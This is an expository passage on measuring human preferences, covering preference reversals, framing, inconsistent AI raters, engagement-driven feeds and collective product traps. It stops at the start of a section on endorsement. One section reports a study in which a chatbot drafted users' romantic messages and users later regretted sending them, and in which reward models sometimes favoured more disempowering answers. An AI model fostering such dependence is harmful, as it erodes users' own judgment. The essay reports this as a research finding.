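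In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found preference reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* that, for one typical pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the bet more likely to win put a higher price on the long shot.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed 13 reasons it might not matter to economics, including weak incentives, bargaining habits and the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists. They paid participants according to their decisions, let them say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for money already won. The reversals persisted and even seemed more common with incentives than without, though that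 comparison depends on how one counts them.

### Why the two answers differ

A reversal could mean that someone's preferences form a cycle. They might prefer the likely win to the long shot, the long shot to $4, and $4 to the likely win. It could also be a failure of procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent methods of asking give the same ranking. In that case, the price someone puts on a bet doesn't match the choice they would make between the bet and that amount in cash.

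Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by adding choices between each bet and a fixed sum. Take someone who chose the likely win but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $6, and offer them $4 in place of each bet:

| Long shot or $4? | Likely win or $4? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4 | Circular preferences |
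| $4 | $4 | Price for the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Likely win | Price for the likely win too low |
| $4 | Likely win | Both prices wrong |

Reversals made up 40% to 50% of responses, which is the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals reflected circular preferences. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, meaning that choosing and pricing produced different rankings. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from pricing the long shot too high. "Too high" means only higher than the person's own choices imply, and Slovic cautions that this doesn't make the choices the true preference.

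One explanation is that people setting a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds, but not by enough. A long shot needs a large adjustment, so its price ends up too high. This seems to happen partly because the prize and the price are both in dollars. When researchers instead offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) proposed instead that the question changes how people combine a bet's probability and value. In some of their data, attractiveness ratings fitted a sum of the two, while prices fitted a product. On this account, someone with stable views about money and risk can still produce two different rankings of the same bets.

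Reversals also happen without gambling, and they can change which option the majority appears to prefer. Tversky and his colleagues asked people to compare $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years. When people chose directly, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. In a problem about road safety, 67% chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the problem with one figure missing and supplied one that made the two programmes equally good. Judging by those figures, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives, so a government could cite either result as what the public wants.

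Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found a similar reversal in preferences between cleaner air and better consumer goods. People favored air quality more when they chose which improvement was more valuable than when they said what they would pay for each. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that the reasons for clean air are nobler than those for a faster computer.

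### How much is random choice?

Lichtenstein and Slovic had ruled out carelessness as the only cause, but random choice could still be part of the explanation. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tried to measure how much it contributed. Their 60 participants each made 90 decisions, one of which counted for real money. Some tasks asked for a cash price, as is usual. Others started from a sum of cash and asked how likely a prize would have to be before the participant would give up the cash for a chance at it. Someone who values one bet more than another, say at $9 rather than $6, should choose it, whether they answered in dollars or in probabilities.

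Collins and James then fitted a noisy-choice model to each person's decisions and compared its predictions with what happened:

| How people answered | Chose likely win, valued long shot more | Chose long shot, valued likely win more |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars: observed | 45% | 3% |
| In dollars: predicted from noise | 21% | 20% |
| In probabilities: observed | 17% | 10% |
| In probabilities: predicted from noise | 23% | 10% |

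Noise alone explains the reversals fairly well when people answer in probabilities, though each pair of bets in that version allowed only one of the two kinds of reversal, so the two observed figures can't be compared directly. It explains them badly when people answer in dollars, where it wrongly predicts about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. Collins and James conclude that reversals have two sources, random choice and the units in which people answer.

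This is a reply to the claim that preferences over bets are hopelessly incoherent, but it doesn't support procedure invariance, because it includes the concession that asking for dollars pushes people towards the long shot. It also doesn't show that asking for probabilities is better, since people answering in probabilities more often valued a bet above another with the same prize and better odds, which is inconsistent with any sensible preference. People's apparent attitudes to risk were also uncorrelated across methods, although those who were noisy under one method tended to be noisy under the others.

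Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and were heavily penalized for inconsistent choices. People answering a survey or rating a chatbot seldom face any of these conditions.

### Framing

A framing effect is a change in preference caused by describing the same options in different words. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the United States is preparing for a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group of students chose between two programmes described by how many people each would save, and another group chose between the same programmes described by how many people would die.

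| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose certain | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the options are the same in both rows. The change in wording moved support for the certain programme by 50 percentage points and reversed the majority. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people avoiding risk when they think about gains and accepting it when they think about losses. Both descriptions are accurate and complete, so more accurate wording would not settle which majority to follow.

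Slovic takes reversals and framing effects as evidence that people construct many of their preferences while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. This applies mainly to complicated or unfamiliar matters. Someone who has drunk coffee every day for twenty years doesn't need to work out whether they like it, but few people have a settled view on how many dollars a wetland is worth. For such questions, Slovic and his colleagues wanted the survey designer to act as an architect rather than an archaeologist, helping people build a defensible answer by taking them through the considerations one at a time.

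A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the question, whereas a constructed preference at least rests on something the person cares about. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of non-attitudes to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues people's answers to the same question months apart were barely related. People with no opinion may still answer to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a great deal when "I don't know" is an option.

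### Ratings and rankings of AI answers

AI developers can ask raters to score each answer separately or to pick the better of two, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic could ask for prices or choices. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two methods using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, raters saw the answers in pairs and picked one or called them equal. The result implied by the scores differed from the direct comparison in 58% of 500 cases. When GPT-3.5 did the rating, the figure was 59.4%.

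Not all of these disagreements are reversals. If a rater gives two answers a 6 each and then slightly prefers one side by side, that counts as a disagreement, but the seven-point scale may just be too coarse to show the difference. Disagreements were also concentrated among answers that raters saw as close in quality. But some of the disagreement looks systematic, since raters tended to give higher scores to answers packed with information and to favour accuracy when comparing two answers directly.

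The format also affected which training method appeared to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several candidate answers. They measured how much each improved on the original model's success rate against a reference model. When people judged by comparing answers, the system trained on comparisons improved on the original by 11.2 percentage points and the system trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the order narrowly reversed, with improvements of 4 points for the system trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on scores. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how good a system is.

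### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people who rate AI systems give conflicting answers to nearly the same question. They used PRISM, whose participants wrote instructions and scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. A program picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The researchers counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100, roughly one standard deviation of the differences. The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

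The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem. The program matched pairs by prompt, but participants were scoring answers, and a person can reasonably give 80 to one answer and 40 to another answer to the same prompt. Of the 136 conflicting pairs that the researchers examined more closely, only 65 had identical answers. The conflict rate also stayed between 54% and 55% as the researchers varied the required similarity of the prompts from loose to exact. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it would also be expected if differences between answers, rather than inconsistent raters, caused most of the conflicts. In the main count for PRISM, only 19.9% of 683 pairs conflicted overall, which is hard to reconcile with a typical rate above one half.

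The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which somebody scored exactly the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | What to do with such ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Drop them or give them less weight |
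| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | Use them |

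The distinctions matter because each type needs a different remedy. Collecting more ratings of "Hello" won't help, because nobody holds a view about it. Someone who wavers over the Kanye West answer may be weighing balance against evasiveness, and a clearer question could address each.

However, these proportions can't show what share of ratings in general are non-attitudes, because there are only 44 cases, all selected for being inconsistent. The proportions also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had a reason that the record doesn't show, such as comparing it with other replies on the screen.

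Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens if a developer removes inconsistent raters. For PluriHarms, they divided the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as child safety or privacy, by the variance expected if the same number of prompts were drawn at random from everything that person had rated:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of scores in a random set}}.$$

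A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. In simulated panels of five people, keeping only this half flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This is a large effect for a routine step in data cleaning, but it doesn't show that the flipped verdicts are better. The filter removed half the raters and flipped the verdicts on 17 prompts. Keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11, so some changes may come from using a different and smaller group. The ratio may also measure something other than inconsistency. A person who gives 10 to a mild question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one has high variance within that theme, though both scores may be considered and stable, while someone who rates everything on the theme at 90 looks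 more consistent. The filter may therefore favour people who react to the topic over people who look at the particular request, which could explain why it makes the verdicts stricter.

One objection is that better statistical models could absorb the noise, for instance by estimating how reliable each rater is. The researchers reply that a model with one kind of noise can't distinguish a person with no opinion from a person whose opinion depends on the wording. Another objection is that the raters were just not paying attention, but the researchers note that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and wording. A third is that checking is expensive. They reply that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. That seems like good value, since without repeated items nobody can tell how stable the ratings are. They concede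 that the problem may be less common elsewhere, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

### When the question leaves out an option

Stable answers can still mislead if the format doesn't let people say what they think. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) describes the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed, and the player chose between two outcomes in which different people or animals would die. The game collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also showed some preference for sparing women over men and high-status people over low-status people.

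Bigman and Gray objected in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that the Moral Machine game gave players no way to say that a person's sex or status should not matter. In their own studies, they added an option to treat the two sides equally, and large majorities chose it for sex, age and status.

An invented example shows how both results can come from the same people. Suppose 70 out of 100 people want a car to ignore sex, 20 want it to spare women and 10 want it to spare men. If the 70 have to pick a side and toss a coin, the tally is 55 to 45 for sparing women. This looks like a modest public preference, though 80 people would reject the rule. If the 70 lean slightly towards women when forced to choose, the tally becomes more lopsided, but still only 20 people want the rule. Collecting forty million forced answers would give a very precise estimate of the tally without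 showing that most people want the car to ignore sex.

Awad and several of his co-authors published a reply defending their approach. There is a reasonable case for forced choices, but it supports asking people both with and without the option to treat everyone equally. A car with failed brakes has to go somewhere, and "treat people equally" doesn't specify whether it should stay in its lane, pick at random or save the larger group. Equality is also an easy answer to give in the abstract, and people who choose it may still feel that the car should avoid a child when they see the two outcomes. Forced choices show which way people lean when they must trade one life against another, and the equality option shows whether they want a car to act on that leaning at all. A regulator who had only the forced-choice answers could easily mistake the leaning for support for a rule.

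### Which errors averaging removes

A common defence of noisy data is that errors cancel out over many people. Whether they do depends on the kind of error. Suppose the score that person *i* gives option *x* is

$$s_i(x) = u_i(x) + b(x) + e_i(x),$$

where *u* is the score that reflects the person's preference, *b* is a push that the question gives everyone, and *e* is that person's own random error, which is zero on average. The mean score over *n* people is then the mean of *u*, plus *b*, plus the mean of *e*. If the random errors are independent and typically about 20 points, their mean is typically about 20/√*n*, which is 2 points for 100 people and 0.2 points for 10,000. A shared push of 10 points is still 10 points however many people take part. It does no harm to the ranking if every option gets the same push, but the dollar question raises long shots more than likely wins.

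Two pairs of prompts from PluriHarms illustrate the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the prompts within each pair to be the same request in different words. In one pair, about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences almost cancelled out. In the other, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far apart, but the differences mostly went the same way, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, and only one researcher made the judgment. But if they are equivalent, recruiting more raters would not close the gap.

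Aggregating votes takes more care than aggregating scores, because even independent mistakes can change the winner if one side makes more of them. Suppose 55 people prefer x and 45 prefer y. If everyone votes for the wrong option 20% of the time, x still wins on average, by 53 to 47. If only the supporters of x make such mistakes, 11 of their votes go to y on average, and y wins by 56 to 44. So if inconsistent raters tend to find fewer requests harmful, the majority vote may not reflect what most people think, even when each person's mistakes are random.

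Designers can use randomisation to turn some shared biases into noise. If people tend to favour whichever answer comes first, showing the answers in random order makes the advantage cancel out. Randomising the wording is less satisfactory, because there may be no neutral wording to recover. In the disease problem, the majority choice would depend on the share of respondents who got each version. If half got each, about 47% would choose the certain programme and it would lose. If two-thirds got the version about lives saved, about 55% would choose it and it would win.

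## The gap between what people choose and what they say

Even a person who gives the same answer however a question is worded may not act on it. Someone can say every morning that they want to spend less time on their phone and then spend every evening on it. There are at least two possible explanations, and the person's phone records would look the same under either. The person may have trouble doing what they want, and would be glad if their own behaviour changed while everyone else's stayed the same. Or they may be responding sensibly to what other people do, and would want to change only if others did too.

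### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform user who has trouble doing what they want. As the user scrolls through posts or videos, an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen shares control with a deliberate self that thinks ahead. The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's actual ones. It also assumes that the platform's owners want only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from chasing advertising revenue. The owners can observe how long each session lasts, their measure of engagement, but not what the user gets out of it.

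The model has four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | Average value of an item to the deliberate self, while it is still interested |
| *W* | Value of what the user could have done instead in the time one item takes |
| *q* | Chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more |
| *p* | Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so the user goes on to the next one without deciding to |

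Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* moreishness, after food that is hard to stop eating.

A session has two parts. While the deliberate self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item on average. This part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, because the deliberate self loses interest with probability 1 − *q* after each one. From then on the items are worth nothing to the user, who can leave only when one fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average, and each costs the user *W*. The average session length *T* and the average value of a session *S* are therefore

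$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The deliberate self knows these averages and decides whether to open the app. If *S* would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose a change in the content makes sessions longer by Δ*T* items. If only *q* has risen, the value of a session changes by (*v* − *W*)Δ*T*, which is a gain as long as the content is better than the alternative. If only *p* has risen, the value changes by −*W*Δ*T*, which is a loss. If both have risen, the value falls whenever the loss from the extra unwanted items exceeds the gain from the extra wanted ones, even though sessions are longer. The owners see only Δ*T*, so they can't tell which of these has happened.

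For example, let *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, and suppose the owners try out more and more moreish content:

| *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions double in length while their value to the user falls to zero. At *p* = 0.9, a session would last 14 items and be worth −4, so the user quits the app. The owners see a change that had been working well suddenly drive away their keenest user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (*p*) varies, the content with the longest sessions always has a value of exactly zero to the user. Sessions would also last nine items if *p* stayed at 0 and *q* rose to 8/9, but they would then be worth 9 to the user, rather than the 1 they are worth when a higher *p* makes them that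 long.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. If *v* in this example equals 2 + 0.8*p*, the value of a session rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5. Owners who stopped there would have helped the user. But engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, when sessions last between 13 and 14 items and are again worth nothing.

Session length can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to pair their earphones with their phone would like one clear video, but a series of unclear ones will keep them watching for longer. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving them less per item. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising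 value if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. So behaviour may be a better guide to what people want from science lectures than to what they want from celebrity gossip.

Under the model, some behaviour is still evidence of what users value. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back must expect to get something out of it. But this shows only that the app's value to them is above zero, and only if they predict their own sessions correctly. Someone who always wrongly expects to watch just one video will keep coming back to an app that makes them worse off. The model also assumes, without argument, that the deliberate self should take priority.

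### Past choices and written instructions

Asking people for instructions avoids relying on behaviour, which can mislead, but people may find it hard to put what they want into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* compared choices with instructions in an experiment using lotteries. Its 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then, with those choices in front of them, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from a person's first 13 choices, and another predicted them from the instructions alone. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because an agent's decision could determine their bonus.

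The agent with the past choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from problems designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. With two choices from the easy problems, where one lottery was clearly better, the agent reached only 68%.

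The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing instructions. They had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, and an agent that followed these got 73%, about the same as an agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's own averaged 239, so part of the problem may be that people wrote too little. But the comparison can't show that people failed to say what they meant, because Claude was describing how they had chosen and some of them may have been describing how they wanted to choose.

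The results also varied a lot between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest were tied. For people whose choices fitted the standard theory of risk, neither source had a significant advantage. Others departed from the theory, for example by preferring a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switching to the larger prize when the chances of winning each were reduced in the same proportion. Both agents predicted these people less accurately, but accuracy fell more for the agent with the instructions. The advantage of past choices was about six points larger among people who showed such patterns at every opportunity. This may be because such preferences take more words to describe.

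Letting people choose which source their agent used did not reliably give them the agent that predicted them better. Leaving out ties, 56% of participants picked the better predictor, which is not significantly different from chance. They were mostly trying to pick the better one, since 82% chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate.

An agent that has both sources also needs a way to handle conflicts between them. Claude made different predictions from the two sources in 25% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did in 28%. When the researchers gave each model both sources, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of its conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. They suggest, but did not test, that this difference comes from the companies' training methods, because Anthropic's puts more emphasis on stated goals. A person who gives two assistants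 the same history and instructions may get different decisions because the assistants weight the two sources differently. Probably few users know this.

The experiment judged agents by what people chose later, which favours the revealed layer. Any habit or bias that affected someone's first 13 choices probably affected the next 13 as well. Suppose a person writes "always take the higher average payment" but keeps taking the safer lottery. An agent that follows the instruction loses a point each time, even if the person would have been grateful for its decision. Lotteries don't involve much temptation, so later choices are a reasonable standard here. They would be a bad standard for the owner of the smart pantry, whose past snacking would predict their future snacking very well. The researchers note that agents are harder to evaluate where the two layers may diverge, for instance because people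 give too much weight to the present or want to look good.

### Feeds that people use and feeds that they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each participant, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicting actions such as replying, reposting or lingering. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

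Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. If time spent were a good guide to what people say they want, they should have clearly preferred the algorithm's posts to recent ones. They preferred them by only 0.06 standard deviations overall, and they liked the algorithm's political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also selected posts that were angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Recent posts already reflect people's decisions about whom to follow, so the algorithm added anger beyond what those decisions had produced.

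Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each user said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer posts by the other political side and fewer posts attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The simulation chose from only about twenty posts per user, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so it can't show what a real feed of this kind would contain. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more of them.

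The results for "revealed preference" depend heavily on which behaviour counts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts those people followed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the values in the posts matched the user's own ranking exactly, and −1 that it was the reverse.

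| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 |
| Posts that the algorithm promotes | −0.15 |
| Posts they repost (Democrats / Republicans) | 0.41 / 0.28 |
| Posts they like (Democrats / Republicans) | 0.25 / 0.22 |
| Posts they reply to (Democrats / Republicans) | −0.07 / 0.06 |

People's follows, likes and reposts agree fairly well with what they say they value, but their replies do not, because people often reply to a post to argue with it. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so it may be treating arguments as strong signs of interest. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop, in which users argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. They haven't tested the loop directly, and their data on users' own behaviour cover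 only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If they are right, much of the apparent conflict between the layers on X comes from misreading behaviour, and a company could reduce it without asking users anything.

For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues had 898 people rate how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used these ratings to train one recommendation algorithm to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each reacted to 42 articles and then received a recommendation chosen by one of the algorithms or at random. The ideal-preference algorithm was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference algorithm was more likely to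 recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

For 2,504 people the two algorithms would have recommended different articles. Their responses, on a seven-point scale except for the first row, were as follows:

| Measure | Actual-preference algorithm | Ideal-preference algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
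| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Each algorithm did better on the measures closest to the question that had trained it. A company that counts clicks would conclude that the actual-preference algorithm is better, and one that asks about time well spent would conclude the opposite. Willingness to use the service again and willingness to pay for it are more neutral measures. Both were higher with the ideal-preference algorithm, willingness to pay by about a fifth, but the differences are modest, and hypothetical bias may have inflated the answers because nobody had to act on them. Participants also had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, whereas people on a real platform can scroll past a worthy article and get no benefit from it.

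The "actual" preferences in this experiment were also self-reported. People could say that they wanted to read the scandal story more than they would ideally want to, so a survey that asks both questions can pick up part of the conflict. The ideal answers may still not be reflectively endorsed, because participants rated 52 articles in a row and some may have given the answer they thought a serious person ought to give.

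### Approval at the time and regret later

Chatbot users can express approval by clicking a thumbs-up button. The click is a statement, but people make it quickly and in the mood of the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined how such approval relates to conversations that might work against the user's own values. It used automated tools to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote the messages word for word, with advice on when to send them.

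Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the user might come away with a distorted view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and saying they should have trusted their own intuition.

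This resembles Ana's case, in which she at first approves of the assistant that agrees with her, but no longer does when she looks back. The evidence for later regret is much weaker than the evidence for approval. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they know about regret only when a user mentioned it to Claude, and they don't know how many others regretted a message or were glad they had sent it. They also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI rather than a momentary one. To find out, a company would have to ask the same people about the same conversations weeks later.

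The ratings matter because developers use similar data in training. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering of two responses. So switching from behaviour to statements doesn't by itself protect users from their short-term preferences, since a thumbs-up may be more like a click than a considered answer to a questionnaire.

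### When other people cause the gap

People may also do something they wish nobody did, even when self-control isn't the problem. Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call a product a "product market trap" when many people feel pressure to use it because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports the main evidence, an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked each student to put a price on three arrangements, each lasting four weeks. In the first, the student would deactivate their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. In the second, the student would deactivate it while the other participating students at their university were paid to do the same. In the third, all participating students, including the one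 answering, would have their accounts deactivated, and the student could either demand money or offer to pay for this to happen. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university, so the answers could have real consequences.

The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform on their own and $39 to leave if the other users were leaving too. But they would pay an average of $24 to have everyone leave, themselves included. When non-users were included, the average amount people would pay for this rose to $43.

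If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, these averages imply the following values for a typical user:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| User stays on TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| User leaves | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is the −$24 less the $55 the user would need to leave TikTok while the others stay. In both columns the user does better by staying, so an observer will see them using TikTok whatever the others do. Yet they would rather nobody used it (bottom right) than everybody did (top left). A user can sensibly do both, because using TikTok is a choice about their own account, while wishing it gone is about everyone's. The table uses averages, so it won't describe every student. It also suggests that an agreement to leave together might not last, since the typical user would be tempted to go back, though some of that temptation may come from people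 outside the university still being on TikTok.

A lack of self-control doesn't explain these results well. Someone who wanted to be saved from their own scrolling should be glad to leave even if others stayed, and might pay to do so, but the average user wanted $55 to leave. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people why they still used the apps, the most common reason was fear of missing out. To check whether students were just expressing hostility to technology companies or phones, they repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which people lose little by not using, even when others do. People still wanted these apps to exist. In a further survey, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without any of those brands, though the question was hypothetical.

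What someone would do instead of using a product also depends on what other people do. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued alternative social apps much more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they alone had to leave. How individuals behave after quitting alone is therefore a poor guide to what they would want if everybody quit.

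Self-driving cars could create the same kind of conflict between the car a person buys and the rule they support. In an invented example, every resident of a town owns a self-driving car with a choice of two settings. Protective puts the passengers first in an emergency, and Impartial minimises the total number of deaths. Choosing Protective lowers the owner's yearly risk of dying by 1 in a million but adds a total of 3 in a million to everyone else's risks. Each resident is safer with Protective, whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk falls by 1 in a million because of their own car and rises by 3 in a million because of the others, a net increase of 2 in a million. Residents who care only about their own safety would therefore all buy Protective and all vote for a law requiring Impartial. Both the purchases and the votes would accurately reflect what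 they want, so the conflict wouldn't make them hypocrites.

The town also shows that an aggregation procedure can produce a badly wrong result from accurate data. Suppose its planners read each purchase as a preference for a town full of Protective cars. The purchases are unanimous, so by the unanimity principle the planners must rank that town above one full of Impartial cars, even though every resident prefers the opposite. The planners have used choices about individual cars to settle a question about all the cars in town. A manufacturer could make the reverse mistake by treating votes for the law as demand for Impartial cars. A vote for the law doesn't show that a resident would choose Impartial for their own car if there were no law, so the manufacturer would end up with unsold cars.

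The right remedy for a gap between what people choose and what they say depends on its cause. If a user wants an assistant that challenges her, regardless of what other people use, a personal setting is enough and the developer doesn't have to aggregate preferences. A personal setting doesn't help when the problem comes from what others do. Job applicants, for example, might each want an assistant that exaggerates their record as long as their rivals' assistants do, but prefer that none did. To learn whether they would support a common rule, a developer would have to ask whether they want every applicant's assistant, including their own, to stick to the facts.

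## Reflectively endorsed preferences and how to obtain them

Someone who is asked about every job applicant's assistant may be considering the question for the first time, and may answer differently the next day. Reflectively endorsed preferences should be steadier, because the person has already thought about the question. Researchers have tried to obtain them through group discussion and interviews by AI systems, and some have proposed predicting them. What researchers should look for depends on what "endorsement" means. Besides the hypothetical and retrospective senses, an older sense concerns only what a person wants now.

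### What it means to endorse a preference

Take an invented case. Marta takes an opioid every evening. She depends on it, enjoys it and has no wish to stop.

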